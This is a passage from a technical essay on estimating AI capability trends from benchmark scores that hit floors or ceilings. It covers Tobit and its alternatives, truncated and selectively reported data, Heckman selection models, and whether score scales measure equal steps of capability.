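The median method uses only the order of the scores around the line. Powell later proposed symmetrically trimmed least squares, which makes more use of the scores' values but requires symmetric errors.

Suppose a trend line predicts 0.2 for five models whose latent capabilities are −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These are symmetric around 0.2. The floor turns −0.1 into 0, which raises the average score to 0.22. The floor is 0.2 below the prediction, so we restore the symmetry by capping scores at 0.4, which is 0.2 above it. The scores become 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and they average 0.2 again.

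If a model's prediction m is in the lower half of the scale, we cap its score at 2m. If m is in the upper half, the ceiling is the nearer limit, so we raise any score below 2m − 1 to 2m − 1. We drop models whose predictions are at or beyond a limit, because no symmetric range around the prediction remains. We don't know the predictions in advance, so we start with a rough line, cap or raise the scores based on its predictions, fit a new line by least squares, and repeat until the line stops changing.

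On the seven releases from the worked example, the ordinary least-squares line predicts values beyond the limits for the first and last releases, so the trimming method drops both. None of the other five scores needs trimming, and a line through them has a slope of exactly 0.25, which doesn't change when the procedure is repeated. Tobit's slope for the same data was 0.303, with its standard deviation set to 0.10. The example contains no noise, so this comparison makes the trimming method look better than it would on noisy data.

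The repeated fitting can also stop at a wrong answer. With a floor at zero, a line that predicts zero everywhere satisfies the fitting equation, because every observation drops out. Powell therefore defines the estimator as the line that minimises a particular sum of squares. An analyst should run the fitting from several starting lines and compare the results, because Olsen's guarantee of a single peak applies only to the Tobit likelihood.

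Powell compared the trimming method with Tobit in simulations of 200 observations, about half of them at the floor. With normal errors, Tobit was roughly three times as efficient, mainly because trimming discarded about half the data. Tobit also had a smaller typical error when the tails were moderately heavy. Errors from the Laplace distribution, which has twice the kurtosis of the normal, biased its slope estimate by only 3%. Trimming was better when the tails were extreme, as in a mixture of two normal distributions whose standard deviations differed by a factor of nine.

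Tobit's bias was much larger when the spread of errors changed along the line. Powell suggests that unequal variance may be a more serious problem than non-normality in censored regression. That seems likely for benchmarks too, at least while about half the scores are interior. As Powell points out, the simulations probably make Tobit look better than it is because they used a single, symmetrically distributed explanatory variable. Release dates are often close to this pattern, but they become lopsided when most models in a data set are recent.

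These methods may be most useful as a check on Tobit. If all the assumptions hold, Tobit and the trimming method should give similar slopes in a large sample. A clear disagreement is evidence against the Tobit assumptions, but the trimmed slope could also be wrong, because skewed errors or a curved trend would affect that method too.

### Estimating the shape of the errors

A more ambitious approach is to keep the likelihood and replace its bell curve with a more flexible one. Arellano and Bover use a mixture of two bell curves with the same centre. If a share p of the models has standard deviation s₂ and the rest have s₁, and the trend predicts m, the likelihood factors for a benchmark with a floor are

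- floor: (1 − p) Φ(−m/s₁) + p Φ(−m/s₂)
- interior: (1 − p) (1/s₁) φ((y − m)/s₁) + p (1/s₂) φ((y − m)/s₂)

An outlier can then come from the wide curve without widening the narrow one. But if both standard deviations are free, s₁ can shrink towards zero around a single interior score, and the likelihood again has no maximum. Arellano and Bover avoid this by fixing the ratio of the two variances, fitting the model, and repeating for other ratios.

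They applied the method to the weekly working hours of 2,539 married women in Britain, 42.5% of whom had no paid work. Allowing heavy tails raised the log-likelihood by 24 and made most of the estimated effects 10% to 20% larger. Allowing skewed errors as well raised the log-likelihood by another 69 and changed the results much more. For example, the estimated effect of other household income was −0.19 with normal errors, −0.21 with heavy tails, and −0.13 with both heavy tails and skewness.

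Arellano and Bover concluded that the skewness probably came from a mistake elsewhere in the model, not from the errors themselves. The same problem can arise with benchmarks. If capability accelerates and an analyst fits a straight line, the latest AI systems will lie far above it and the errors will look skewed. A flexible error distribution could then absorb part of the acceleration that the analyst wanted to measure.

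*Type I Tobit Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for Censored Outcome Regression* (O'Neill, 2022) goes further with TOBART, a method that replaces the straight line with a sum of decision trees. Each tree divides the data into groups and assigns a value to each group. In the most flexible version, the errors come from a mixture of bell curves, and the data help determine how many curves the mixture needs. A prior distribution on the curves' widths discourages the collapse that Arellano and Bover prevented by fixing a ratio.

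The computer fits the model by repeating a cycle thousands of times. In each cycle, it draws a plausible latent value for each limit score from the part of the current error distribution beyond the limit. It then updates the trees as if the data were complete, and the error distribution to match the new residuals. The variation between cycles shows how uncertain the results are. O'Neill found that the flexible errors can improve predictions when the true errors aren't normal.

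For a benchmark trend, the flexible errors are more useful than the trees. Standard trees predict a constant value beyond the last date in the data, so they can't extend a trend. A few dozen models are also too few to estimate both a flexible trend and a flexible error distribution. An analyst could keep the straight-line trend and use the mixture only for the errors.

The data can't directly show the shape of the errors beyond a benchmark's floor or ceiling. It can be inferred if the trend passes through the middle of the scale, where both tails are visible, and the shape stays the same as scores approach the ceiling. The fit can then use the tails seen in the middle to estimate those hidden at the ceiling. Those tails may be a poor guide if the models near the ceiling are of a new kind, such as the first reasoning models.

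### High percentiles and a curve that levels off

Zhang and colleagues avoid a bell curve in a different way. They wanted to know what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training computation. They used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly evaluated sets of scores, mostly from openly available models, on six benchmarks. Outliers were common in every model family, so they estimated the 98th percentile instead of the maximum. The curve they fitted is

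q = y₀ + L × G(a + bz)

where z is the logarithm of the computation, G is the logistic curve, y₀ is the lowest value of the curve and y₀ + L is its highest.

The method estimates a high percentile by penalising errors unequally. The penalty for a score one point above the curve is 49 times the penalty for a score one point below it, so about 2% of the scores lie above the best-fitting curve. Smoothing the penalty slightly makes the curve easier to fit. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the errors, and it estimates the benchmark's apparent ceiling instead of fixing it at 100%.

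They fitted the curves to one period's models and checked whether 98% of the next period's models fell below them. The share missed 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for a constant that ignored computation. On four of the six benchmarks, it was never off by more than 2 points. On difficult mathematics, more of the newer models than expected scored above the old curve, so the score attainable with a given amount of computation was still rising.

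Like Powell's median method, the approach does not need normal errors, but its curve describes attainable scores. Once the curve levels off, it provides no information about capability beyond the test. The 98th percentile also reaches a ceiling before the median does, so it stops being informative sooner. Near a floor, it becomes informative before the median because the best models leave the floor first. A high percentile would therefore suit a new benchmark that most models still fail, provided there are enough models. In a sample of 30, fewer than one would be expected to score above the 98th percentile, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the best one or two scores.

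## What if scores at the limits are left out of the data?

Tobit and its alternatives can use a floor or ceiling score only if it is in the data. Many such scores are missing because a developer didn't publish them, nobody ran the test, or an analyst deleted the result. The data are then truncated, and analysts have to estimate the trend from the interior scores alone.

### How limit scores go missing

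Developers often stop reporting a benchmark once their models score near its maximum. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares Indian models with four leading models: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. It found no published scores for any of the four on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. An MMLU trend line extended to August 2026 with these data would include Sarvam-105B but none of the models ahead of it.

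Saturation is the most likely reason for a missing score, but Agarwal and Jain warn that a developer may also omit a benchmark because of cost, strategy or positioning. The public record doesn't show whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and kept the result private. Claude Opus 5 had the survey's best score on SWE-bench Pro, 79.2%, yet Anthropic published no score for it on three other programming benchmarks. There is no basis for treating the three missing scores as ceiling or floor scores. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that developers can publish the benchmarks on which a model does well and leave out the rest.

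Weaker models often have no scores on hard benchmarks. No Indian model in the survey had a score on ARC-AGI-2, on four demanding programming benchmarks or on any cybersecurity benchmark. Low scores sometimes appear, such as Sarvam-105B's 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. But as *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) notes, leaderboards rarely run every model on every benchmark. A second source seldom supplies the missing scores. In the records behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026), 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

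Leaving out scores at either limit tends to flatten a fitted trend. If weak early models are missing, the early average is too high, and if strong recent models are missing, the recent average is too low.

Analysts create more gaps when they delete extreme scores or incomplete records. Deletion does little harm if the gaps are unrelated to capability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, checked this for a leaderboard on which 181 of 4,576 models (4%) lacked complete results. Kearns found no relationship between the gaps and model size, publication date or overall performance, and so dropped those models, which seems safe for such a small share of the data. Dropping leading models that lack MMLU scores would not be safe, since those scores are probably missing because the models are so capable.

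### The truncated likelihood

Suppose a benchmark has a floor at 0, errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, and only models with positive scores appear in the data. The table shows what happens as latent capability rises.

| Latent mean | Share of models above the floor | Average of all scores, with zeros | Average of positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 2% | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| −0.10 | 16% | 0.008 | 0.053 |
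| 0 | 50% | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 0.10 | 84% | 0.108 | 0.129 |
| 0.20 | 98% | 0.201 | 0.206 |

When the latent mean rises from −0.10 to 0, the average positive score rises from about 0.053 to 0.080, roughly a quarter of the latent increase. The better models score higher, but many more models now get just above the floor, and their low scores hold the average down. The truncated data omit the clearest sign of progress, which is the rise from 16% to 50% in the share of models above the floor.

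The *truncated likelihood* allows for the missing models. If the trend predicts m = a + bt, the factor for a positive score y is

(1/s) φ((y − m)/s) / Φ(m/s)

The numerator is the same as in Tobin's likelihood. The denominator is the probability that a model released at that time scores above the floor, so the factor describes the score's distribution among the models in the data. There are no factors for scores at the floor. If ceiling scores are missing too, the denominator becomes Φ((1 − m)/s) − Φ(−m/s).

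The denominator in the truncated likelihood makes each score much weaker evidence about the latent mean. In the censored likelihood, the factor for a score of 0.05 is 2.7 times as large with a latent mean of 0 as with −0.10, and 3.3 million times as large as with −0.50. In the truncated likelihood, the factor is slightly larger with −0.10 than with 0, and with −0.50 it is still about half as large. A mean far below the floor makes a positive score very rare, but that rarity doesn't lower the truncated likelihood.

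Amemiya shows that the censored likelihood is the truncated likelihood multiplied by a probit likelihood, which uses only whether each score is above the floor. If s is known, the probit part supplies 93% of the information about the latent mean when that mean is −0.10, and 78% when it is 0. Without the zeros, an analyst would need to test about 15 times as many models to get the same precision in the first case, and 4.5 times as many in the second.

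Discarding zeros to avoid the complications of Tobit only replaces the censoring problem with a truncation problem, as the textbook chapter *Limited Dependent Variables* points out. Least squares is biased when fitted to the positive scores alone, just as it is when the zeros are included.

### Unequal variance does more damage

Tobit estimates can be wrong when the spread of errors differs between models, but leaving out scores at the limits (truncation) makes the problem far worse. In *Estimation in truncated samples when there is heteroscedasticity*, Hurd (1979) studied samples drawn equally from two normal populations with the same mean but different variances, and recorded only the positive values. Arabmazar later compared Hurd's truncated case with the censored one.

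Arabmazar reported a bias of −0.31 with the zeros in the data and −11.74 without them when the true mean was −1 and the standard deviations were 1 and 2. In a milder case, with a true mean of 0 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, the biases were −0.02 and −1.47.

The figure of −11.74 is uncertain. It corresponds to an estimated mean of −12.74, but Hurd had published −34.30 for the same case, and solving the equations again gives about −8.7. The mean is hard to calculate accurately because very different bell curves fit the positive scores almost equally well. Curves centred at −8 and −13, each with a suitable width, give average positive scores that differ by less than 0.003. With any of the three estimates, the bias is more than 20 times as large when the zeros are left out as when they are included.

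Arabmazar's suggested explanation is that unequal variance makes the fitted probability of a positive score wrong, and that probability enters every factor of the truncated likelihood but only the floor factors of the censored one. The truncated estimate also breaks down completely if the standard deviation of the positive scores is at least as large as their average, because the estimated mean then tends to minus infinity. In the case above, the standard deviation is 0.95 and the average is 1.03. A small sample could meet this condition by chance even if all the errors had equal variance.

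Leaving out the scores at the limits can also increase the error in an estimated trend. In the earlier example of two generations of AI models with the same latent mean but different spreads, Tobit estimated a false gain of 1.07. With only the positive scores, the truncated likelihood gives a false gain of about 5.3. According to Amemiya, Hurd also found extremely large biases in some regressions with one explanatory variable.

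### When reporting follows its own rule

The truncated likelihood assumes that a score is missing if and only if it lies at or beyond a limit. But a developer's decision to publish may also depend on other things. The economist James Heckman faced a similar problem with wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* treats the resulting bias as the effect of a variable left out of the regression, and offers a simple way to estimate that variable.

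Heckman's model has one equation for the outcome and another for selection. For a benchmark, they could be

y* = a + bt + e

r* = c + dt + kz + v

The developer reports the score if r* is positive. The error v has a standard deviation of 1, and z is something that affects reporting. If e and v have correlation ρ, the average reported score, ignoring the benchmark's own limits, is

a + bt + ρs × φ(q)/Φ(q), where q = c + dt + kz

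The last term is the omitted variable. To estimate it, the analyst uses a probit regression to predict whether each model has a reported score, calculates φ(q)/Φ(q) for each model, and adds this ratio as a predictor in a least-squares regression fitted to the reported scores.

Suppose s is 0.10, ρ is 0.5, and the share of models with a reported score falls from 84% to 16% as a benchmark becomes less popular. The last term then rises from 0.014 to 0.076, so the average reported score would rise by six percentage points even if capability didn't change. This bias exaggerates progress, whereas leaving out floor or ceiling scores usually understates it, so an analyst can't correct a trend without knowing why scores are missing.

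The method needs a list of all models that could have had a score, with their release dates. It also needs a variable z that affects whether a score is reported but not the score itself, which *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) calls the exclusion restriction. Without such a variable, q depends only on the release date, and φ(q)/Φ(q) is often so close to a straight line that it can barely be separated from the trend in the data.

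*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied the model to benchmark results from Papers with Code, a public machine-learning archive, without any variable that affected only reporting. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation went to its limit of plus or minus 1, a familiar sign that the data can't determine it. Among the other fits, the estimate was 0.87 for one pair of image benchmarks, which suggests that researchers reported the second benchmark when their methods did unusually well on it. For machine translation it was −0.90, which suggests the opposite. The paper presents these results as a caution, not as estimates of selective reporting.

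It proposes conference page limits and the release dates of data sets as possible values of z. Page limits might work for academic papers but have little effect on a company's product announcement. Release dates are promising because a developer may not have had time to run a benchmark that came out a week before its model. But newer benchmarks also tend to be harder and less likely to appear in training data, so the release date could affect the score too. An independent evaluator's backlog might be a better choice, as long as the evaluator doesn't test the most capable models first.

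*Some Statistical Models for Limited Dependent Variables* (Cragg, 1971) offers another approach, a two-part model, and applies it to durable goods, the subject of Tobin's original study. One equation describes whether a household buys anything, and another describes how much it spends if it does. Tobit requires a variable to affect the chance of buying and the amount spent in the same direction. *Limited Dependent Variables* gives fire damage as an example where that restriction fails. Older buildings may be more likely to catch fire, but newer ones lose more value when they do.

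Applied to reporting, the two-part model lets scores rise over time while the chance of publication falls. The likelihood factors are

- no reported score: 1 − Φ(c + dt)
- reported score y: Φ(c + dt) × (1/s) φ((y − m)/s) / Φ(m/s)

The first equation is a probit regression and the second a truncated regression, so the analyst can fit them separately. This again requires a list of models without scores, but no z. However, the model describes only the scores that developers report and can't show what the unreported ones would have been. Heckman's model is better suited to estimating a trend in capability, though few benchmark data sets could support its estimates.

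Cragg's model is more useful when the zeros are in the data and the analyst doubts that Tobit's single equation explains them. Setting c = a/s and d = b/s turns it back into Tobit with a floor, so a likelihood ratio test can compare the two. *Limited Dependent Variables* applies this test to a magazine survey of 6,366 married women, 4,313 of whom reported no time spent in extramarital affairs. Tobit associated longer marriages with more time, while the truncated regression on the positive answers associated them with less. The test statistic was 1,742, against a 5% threshold of about 17, so one equation didn't fit both the zeros and the positive answers. Tobit could fail in the same way on a benchmark if an agent must master the test's software before it can solve any task.

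### What evaluators should record

Floor and ceiling scores are useful even when they seem too uninformative to publish. Evaluators should keep every 0% and 100% in their tables, with the model's release date, the number of tasks and the benchmark version. When a score is missing, they should say whether they didn't run the test, withheld the result, had a run fail, or considered the test unsuitable. Agarwal and Jain had to combine these cases under "not reported" because public sources don't distinguish them.

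Even a count of the missing cases can help. *Limited Dependent Variables* uses a 1987 newspaper report that 2% of American households had incomes of at least $100,000, and that these households averaged $142,000. From these figures and an assumed shape for the income distribution, the chapter estimates an average of $25,554 for all households, close to the official figure of about $25,000. The calculation would have been impossible without the 2% figure. An evaluator who publishes only positive scores could similarly state how many models scored zero, preferably for each release period.

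Developers should also disclose how many versions of a model they tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists selective testing and disclosure as a problem, and notes that companies have sometimes tested several variants to do well on particular benchmarks. Independent evaluators document their tests better than developers do, but still poorly. For 180 model-benchmark pairings that both a developer and an outside party reported, *Evaluation Cards* found that developers filled in none of the basic fields needed to reproduce a result, and outside parties filled in 16.6%.

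To save money, evaluators can test new models on a random sample of 50 questions from a saturated benchmark, which is enough to show that a model is still near the ceiling. If some models haven't been tested at all, an analyst can fit the trend twice, once without them and once with them entered as ceiling scores. The second fit is reasonable only if other evidence suggests that those models would score near the ceiling. For Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, that evidence could be its 91.6% on the harder MMLU-Pro.

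## Are equal steps on the estimated scale equal gains in capability?

Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal scale*, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. First and second could be a tenth of a second apart or ten minutes. Degrees Celsius form an *interval scale*, on which one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere. An ordinal scale of capability is enough to show that AI models are improving. An analyst who wants to show that progress is speeding up needs an interval scale, because that claim compares the size of recent gains with the size of earlier ones.

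The Tobit model assumes that equal steps in benchmark score are equal gains in capability. Between the floor and the ceiling, a rise from 10% to 20% counts as the same gain as a rise from 50% to 60%. Tobit extends this scale beyond the limits. A latent value of 1.25 puts an AI model 25 points above the ceiling, as if the benchmark continued with hypothetical harder questions that models learned to solve at the same rate. Even between the limits, the spacing of the models depends on which questions the benchmark includes.

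### Five scores on four scales

Suppose five models released at equal intervals score 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. No score is at a limit, so Tobit fits a line through them. The gains are 15, 25, 25 and 15 points, so on the percentage scale progress speeds up and then slows down. A logistic link function uses log-odds. The ratio of right to wrong answers triples at each step, from 1:9 to 1:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1, so capability rises by ln 3, or 1.10, each time.

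Other link functions are just as easy to justify. Suppose a model solves a task if it has at least one good idea, and good ideas arrive at random. If it has λ good ideas per task on average, its chance of success is 1 − exp(−λ), and we could measure capability by ln λ. Or suppose it solves a task unless it makes a fatal mistake. If it makes μ fatal mistakes per task on average, its chance of success is exp(−μ), and we could measure capability by −ln μ.

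| Scale | 10% to 25% | 25% to 50% | 50% to 75% | 75% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobit (points) | 15 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Logistic (log-odds) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Good ideas (ln λ) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Fatal mistakes (−ln μ) | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Across the same five scores, progress is steady on the logistic scale, keeps slowing on the third and keeps accelerating on the fourth.

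We can't tell from the data alone which scale is right. The expected score is G(C), where C is capability and G is the link function. If we replace C with H(C), where H is any increasing function, and replace G with a function that undoes H and then applies G, every predicted score stays the same. The change in scores over time depends on both the growth of capability and the shape of G, and both are unknown.

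Having more models at each date would help show whether the spread among models released together is the same at every level when measured in points, as Tobit assumes, or when measured in log-odds. If it were the same in log-odds, a logistic model with normal errors would fit better. But the better fit wouldn't show that each unit of log-odds is an equal gain in capability.

Some changes of pace are large enough to appear on every reasonable scale. A rise from 10% to 15%, then 30%, then 70% would be an acceleration on all four scales in the table. A more uneven scale could still remove that acceleration, but an analyst would need a reason to choose it. It therefore makes sense to fit a trend with several link functions and report an acceleration only if all of them show it.

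### The "no good y-axis" argument

*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this concern to FrontierMath, which has 300 problems. A new model that scores 20 points higher has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that all 60 problems required.

In *General capability*, a later post on the same forum, Lewis (2026) extends the argument to measures that combine many benchmarks and concludes that AI capability has "no good y-axis". In the logistic model of Ho and colleagues, scores from overlapping benchmarks determine the distances between models only because every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Lewis points out that if the shapes can differ, the scores determine little more than the order of the models. Goodness of fit is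 little help in choosing a shape, since the logistic curve and the clipped line fit the scores almost equally well.

Lewis nevertheless considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the overall picture. To show this, Lewis replaced the Epoch Capabilities Index values with the models' ranks, which contain no information about spacing. The correlation between the ranks and the original values was about 0.97, and the charts looked similar.

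That correlation is compatible with a large difference in pace. The squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 also have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks, but the gaps between them grow from almost zero to twice the average gap. The choice of curve may therefore matter more than Lewis suggests for detecting an acceleration.

Even a scale with equal steps could have poor *construct validity*, which is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A Rasch model is a logistic model in which every question has the same slope, so each unit of ability adds the same log-odds of success on every question. Lewis accepts that a Rasch model gives equal steps in the ability to answer maths questions, but argues that this ability isn't the same as being good at maths.

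Kearns found a problem of this kind in leaderboard data. The main capability extracted by a standard factor model seemed to stand in for the size of the AI models, so a trend in it would partly reflect how quickly developers enlarged them. Kearns's alternative assumes that size is one influence on capability and that capability produces the scores, with some measurement error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than methods based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

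### Two measures of the 2024 acceleration

Lewis is more concerned that people design benchmarks around the models of the day. Lewis suggests that the same artefact could explain why the Epoch index and METR's time horizons, which seem to confirm each other, both began to rise faster in about 2024. Reasoning models appeared at about that time, along with many new benchmarks in maths, programming and multi-step reasoning that suited them. In Epoch's fit, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large parameter values.

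METR's suite also combines two kinds of task. The easiest quarter consists mainly of single-step computer actions, and most of the rest are longer software tasks. If success rises faster with capability on the longer tasks, this mix could make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose capability rises by one unit a year, and each unit adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success on the short tasks but 1.0 on the long ones. An analyst who assumes a slope of 0.75 for every task will estimate that growth doubled, from 0.67 units a year while models were mastering the short tasks to 1.33 afterwards.

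The Epoch index gives each benchmark its own slope, so this particular error wouldn't arise there. Any artefact would have to come from the mix of skills, which could happen if newer benchmarks give more weight to what reasoning models do best. Lewis says the evidence is far from conclusive. WeirdML showed no acceleration and has a relatively gentle slope, which fits the explanation, but it is only one benchmark.

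Results on individual tasks test this more directly. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether recent AI models had improved more on hard tasks than on easy ones. They seemed to have in METR's data, but a Rasch model with a single rising ability reproduced most of the pattern, because AI models near the ceiling on easy tasks have room to improve only on hard ones.

Meng and colleagues then used results for 66 models on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems and used it to predict success on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024 exceeded the prediction by about 0.40 log-odds, enough to raise their success rate from 18% to 25%.

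This extra gain seems real, but its effect on an index depends on how many hard programming problems the index contains. An index that added more of them after 2024 would have risen faster for that reason alone. Lewis's explanation is therefore plausible, although nobody has shown how much of the acceleration it accounts for.

### The same problem with test scores and happiness

Economists have found that conclusions about children's progress can depend on the scale too. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) studies whether the reading gap between Black and white American pupils widens in the first years of school. It starts with an imaginary test of three skills that children always learn in the same order. One group has a pupil with no skills and a pupil with two, and the other has a pupil with one skill and a pupil with two. A year later,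 every pupil has learned one more skill.

All three scales put the pupils in the same order, but they disagree about how the gap between the groups' averages changed. The gap stays the same if every skill counts equally, falls from 1.15 standard deviations to zero if the second skill counts for almost nothing, and rises from zero to 1.15 if only the second skill counts for much.

Bond and Lang then searched for order-preserving scales that minimized or maximized the growth of the real gap. The table gives the change between kindergarten and third grade, in standard deviations.

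| Survey | Original scale | Smallest growth | Largest growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth | 0.36 | −0.18 | 0.58 |
| Early Childhood Longitudinal Study | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

These ranges are generous, because the extreme scales in the first survey consisted of a few large jumps, with almost equal scores between them. But growth also depended on the scale when Bond and Lang chose one for a sensible reason. On the scale for the second survey that made early scores best predict later ones, the growth fell to 0.26, and all of it came after first grade.

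Happiness surveys have a worse version of the same problem because people choose from a few ordered answers, such as "very happy" and "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019) show in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that standard statistical models can't determine which of two groups is happier on average unless the groups' variances are exactly equal. Using transformations they considered plausible, they reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research.

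Which group of models has the higher average can also depend on the scale. If three older models score 2%, 30% and 60%, and three newer ones score 20%, 28% and 40%, the older models are ahead by 1.3 percentage points on average. The newer ones are ahead by 0.53 in average log-odds, because the logistic scale stretches the difference between 2% and 20%.

### What a change of scale leaves intact

The first reply to these objections is that many conclusions need only the order of the scores. If each new frontier model scores higher than the last on the same benchmark, and the differences aren't due to chance, the scores will rise on any scale that preserves their order. Such scales also preserve which group has the higher median. In the example with six models, the median older model scores 30% and the median newer one 28%, so the older group's median is higher on every such scale.

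A developer's lead also doesn't depend on the scale if we measure it in time. If one developer's best model scores 60% today and a rival's reached 60% eight months ago, the rival is eight months ahead on that benchmark whether we use points or log-odds. The lead measured in capability would depend on the scale.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tested how often published results depend on treating the steps between survey answers as equal. They reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing and calculated how uneven the steps would have to be to reverse each estimate. They also found in experiments that most people treat the steps as equal or nearly equal.

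About 25% of the results could change sign under a plausible degree of unevenness, and about 60% could under some order-preserving scale. Results with strong statistical support were much less likely to change sign. The relative sizes of effects were less stable than their signs. For example, the estimated effects of unemployment and income usually kept their signs, but the ratio between them could vary a great deal.

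For benchmarks, this reply works for most claims about direction but not for claims about acceleration, which compare the size of later growth with that of earlier growth. Kaiser and Lepinteur ran experiments that showed which scales were plausible. Benchmark analysts need other evidence about the spacing, because an AI model can't report how far apart two scores feel.

### Scales tied to task length

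Another reply is to tie the capability scale to a quantity that has units of its own. Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizons for this. They fitted a line relating estimated capability C to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and checked it on the rest. The relationship had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. In minutes, it is

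horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes, GPT-4.5 about 23 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. The two steps between these models are similar in capability, at 0.49 and 0.56 units. They also multiply the horizon by similar amounts, about 6 and 8, but the first adds 19 minutes and the second adds 158. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, horizons would double roughly every four months.

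Measuring capability by task length gives the units a practical meaning, so claims about the rate of progress make sense. We can also check whether growth in task length is accelerating by seeing whether its doubling time shortens. Whether capability itself has accelerated depends on whether we count minutes or doublings. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings.

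Lewis prefers to count doublings, arguing that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, the exponential growth in horizons would reflect how people's completion times rise with difficulty, and the underlying growth in capability would be closer to linear. Lewis acknowledges that this is partly a matter of interpretation. Someone who wants to know how much paid work AI can take over may have good reason to count hours instead.

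Doublings of task length may not be equal steps in capability either. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI models' successes and failures, then compared it with human completion times. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks 2.26 times as long. But Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

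By that measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be much smaller than the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, whereas the two are nearly equal on Ho and colleagues' scale. High R² values can't establish whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability. A straight line fitted to the squares in the earlier example has an R² of 0.94, even though their growth speeds up throughout.

Converting scores to an outside quantity can introduce errors if the scores are noisy. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average years of schooling that pupils with that score eventually completed. Before they corrected for measurement error, the gap between Black and white pupils still seemed to grow rapidly in the early school years. After the correction, it was roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade,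 at about 0.7 years of schooling in reading and almost a full year in maths.

Noise could affect the link to task length in a similar way. If random error made up a tenth of the variance in Ho and colleagues' capability estimates, their slope of 3.69 would be about a tenth too low, and the doubling time calculated from it would be too long. If recent estimates were noisier than older ones, the noise could also distort the comparison between recent and earlier growth.

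### Describing difficulty directly

A third reply is to describe what tasks demand instead of inferring their difficulty from scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), in which a language model rates questions from 20 public benchmarks on 18 written scales covering different kinds of knowledge and reasoning. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls these scales absolute because they allow comparisons between otherwise dissimilar tasks. An AI model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it would answer half the questions correctly, provided that the questions demand no higher level on the other scales.

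ADeLe also addresses construct validity, because its ratings can show that a supposed reasoning test mainly demands knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that defining the scales in advance is better than extracting one to three factors from whichever benchmarks are available. According to the blog, so few factors are inconsistent with the uneven abilities of AI models.

The written descriptions give each level a concrete meaning and support claims about whether capability rose or fell. On the knowledge scales, level 3 corresponds to high school, level 4 to undergraduate study and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change a model's level, though it can change a model's score in an index whose values are all estimated together.

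But the descriptions don't make the levels equally far apart. If AI models took two years to rise from level 3 to level 4 and one year to rise from level 4 to level 5, that would be an acceleration in capability only if the two steps were equally large. The task-length scale is easier to interpret because, above the lowest levels, each level represents about ten times as much human working time as the one below it. It therefore supports claims about the rate of progress, though it remains uncertain whether equal multiples of working time are equal gains in capability.

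ADeLe's scales have no upper limit in principle, but the first version contains no questions above level 5. An estimate above that level depends on extending a fitted curve past the hardest questions, so strong models can saturate this test too.

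## What other data can reveal ability beyond the limits?

Tobit relies on the assumption that the trend and the bell curve of errors continue unchanged beyond the score limits. More scores at a limit can't show whether that is true, but evaluators can collect data that still differ between models when the scores don't. They can study how models solve the tasks when scores are at the ceiling, and let models try each task many times when scores are at the floor. Results for individual questions can help at both limits.

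### How models solve tasks they all solve

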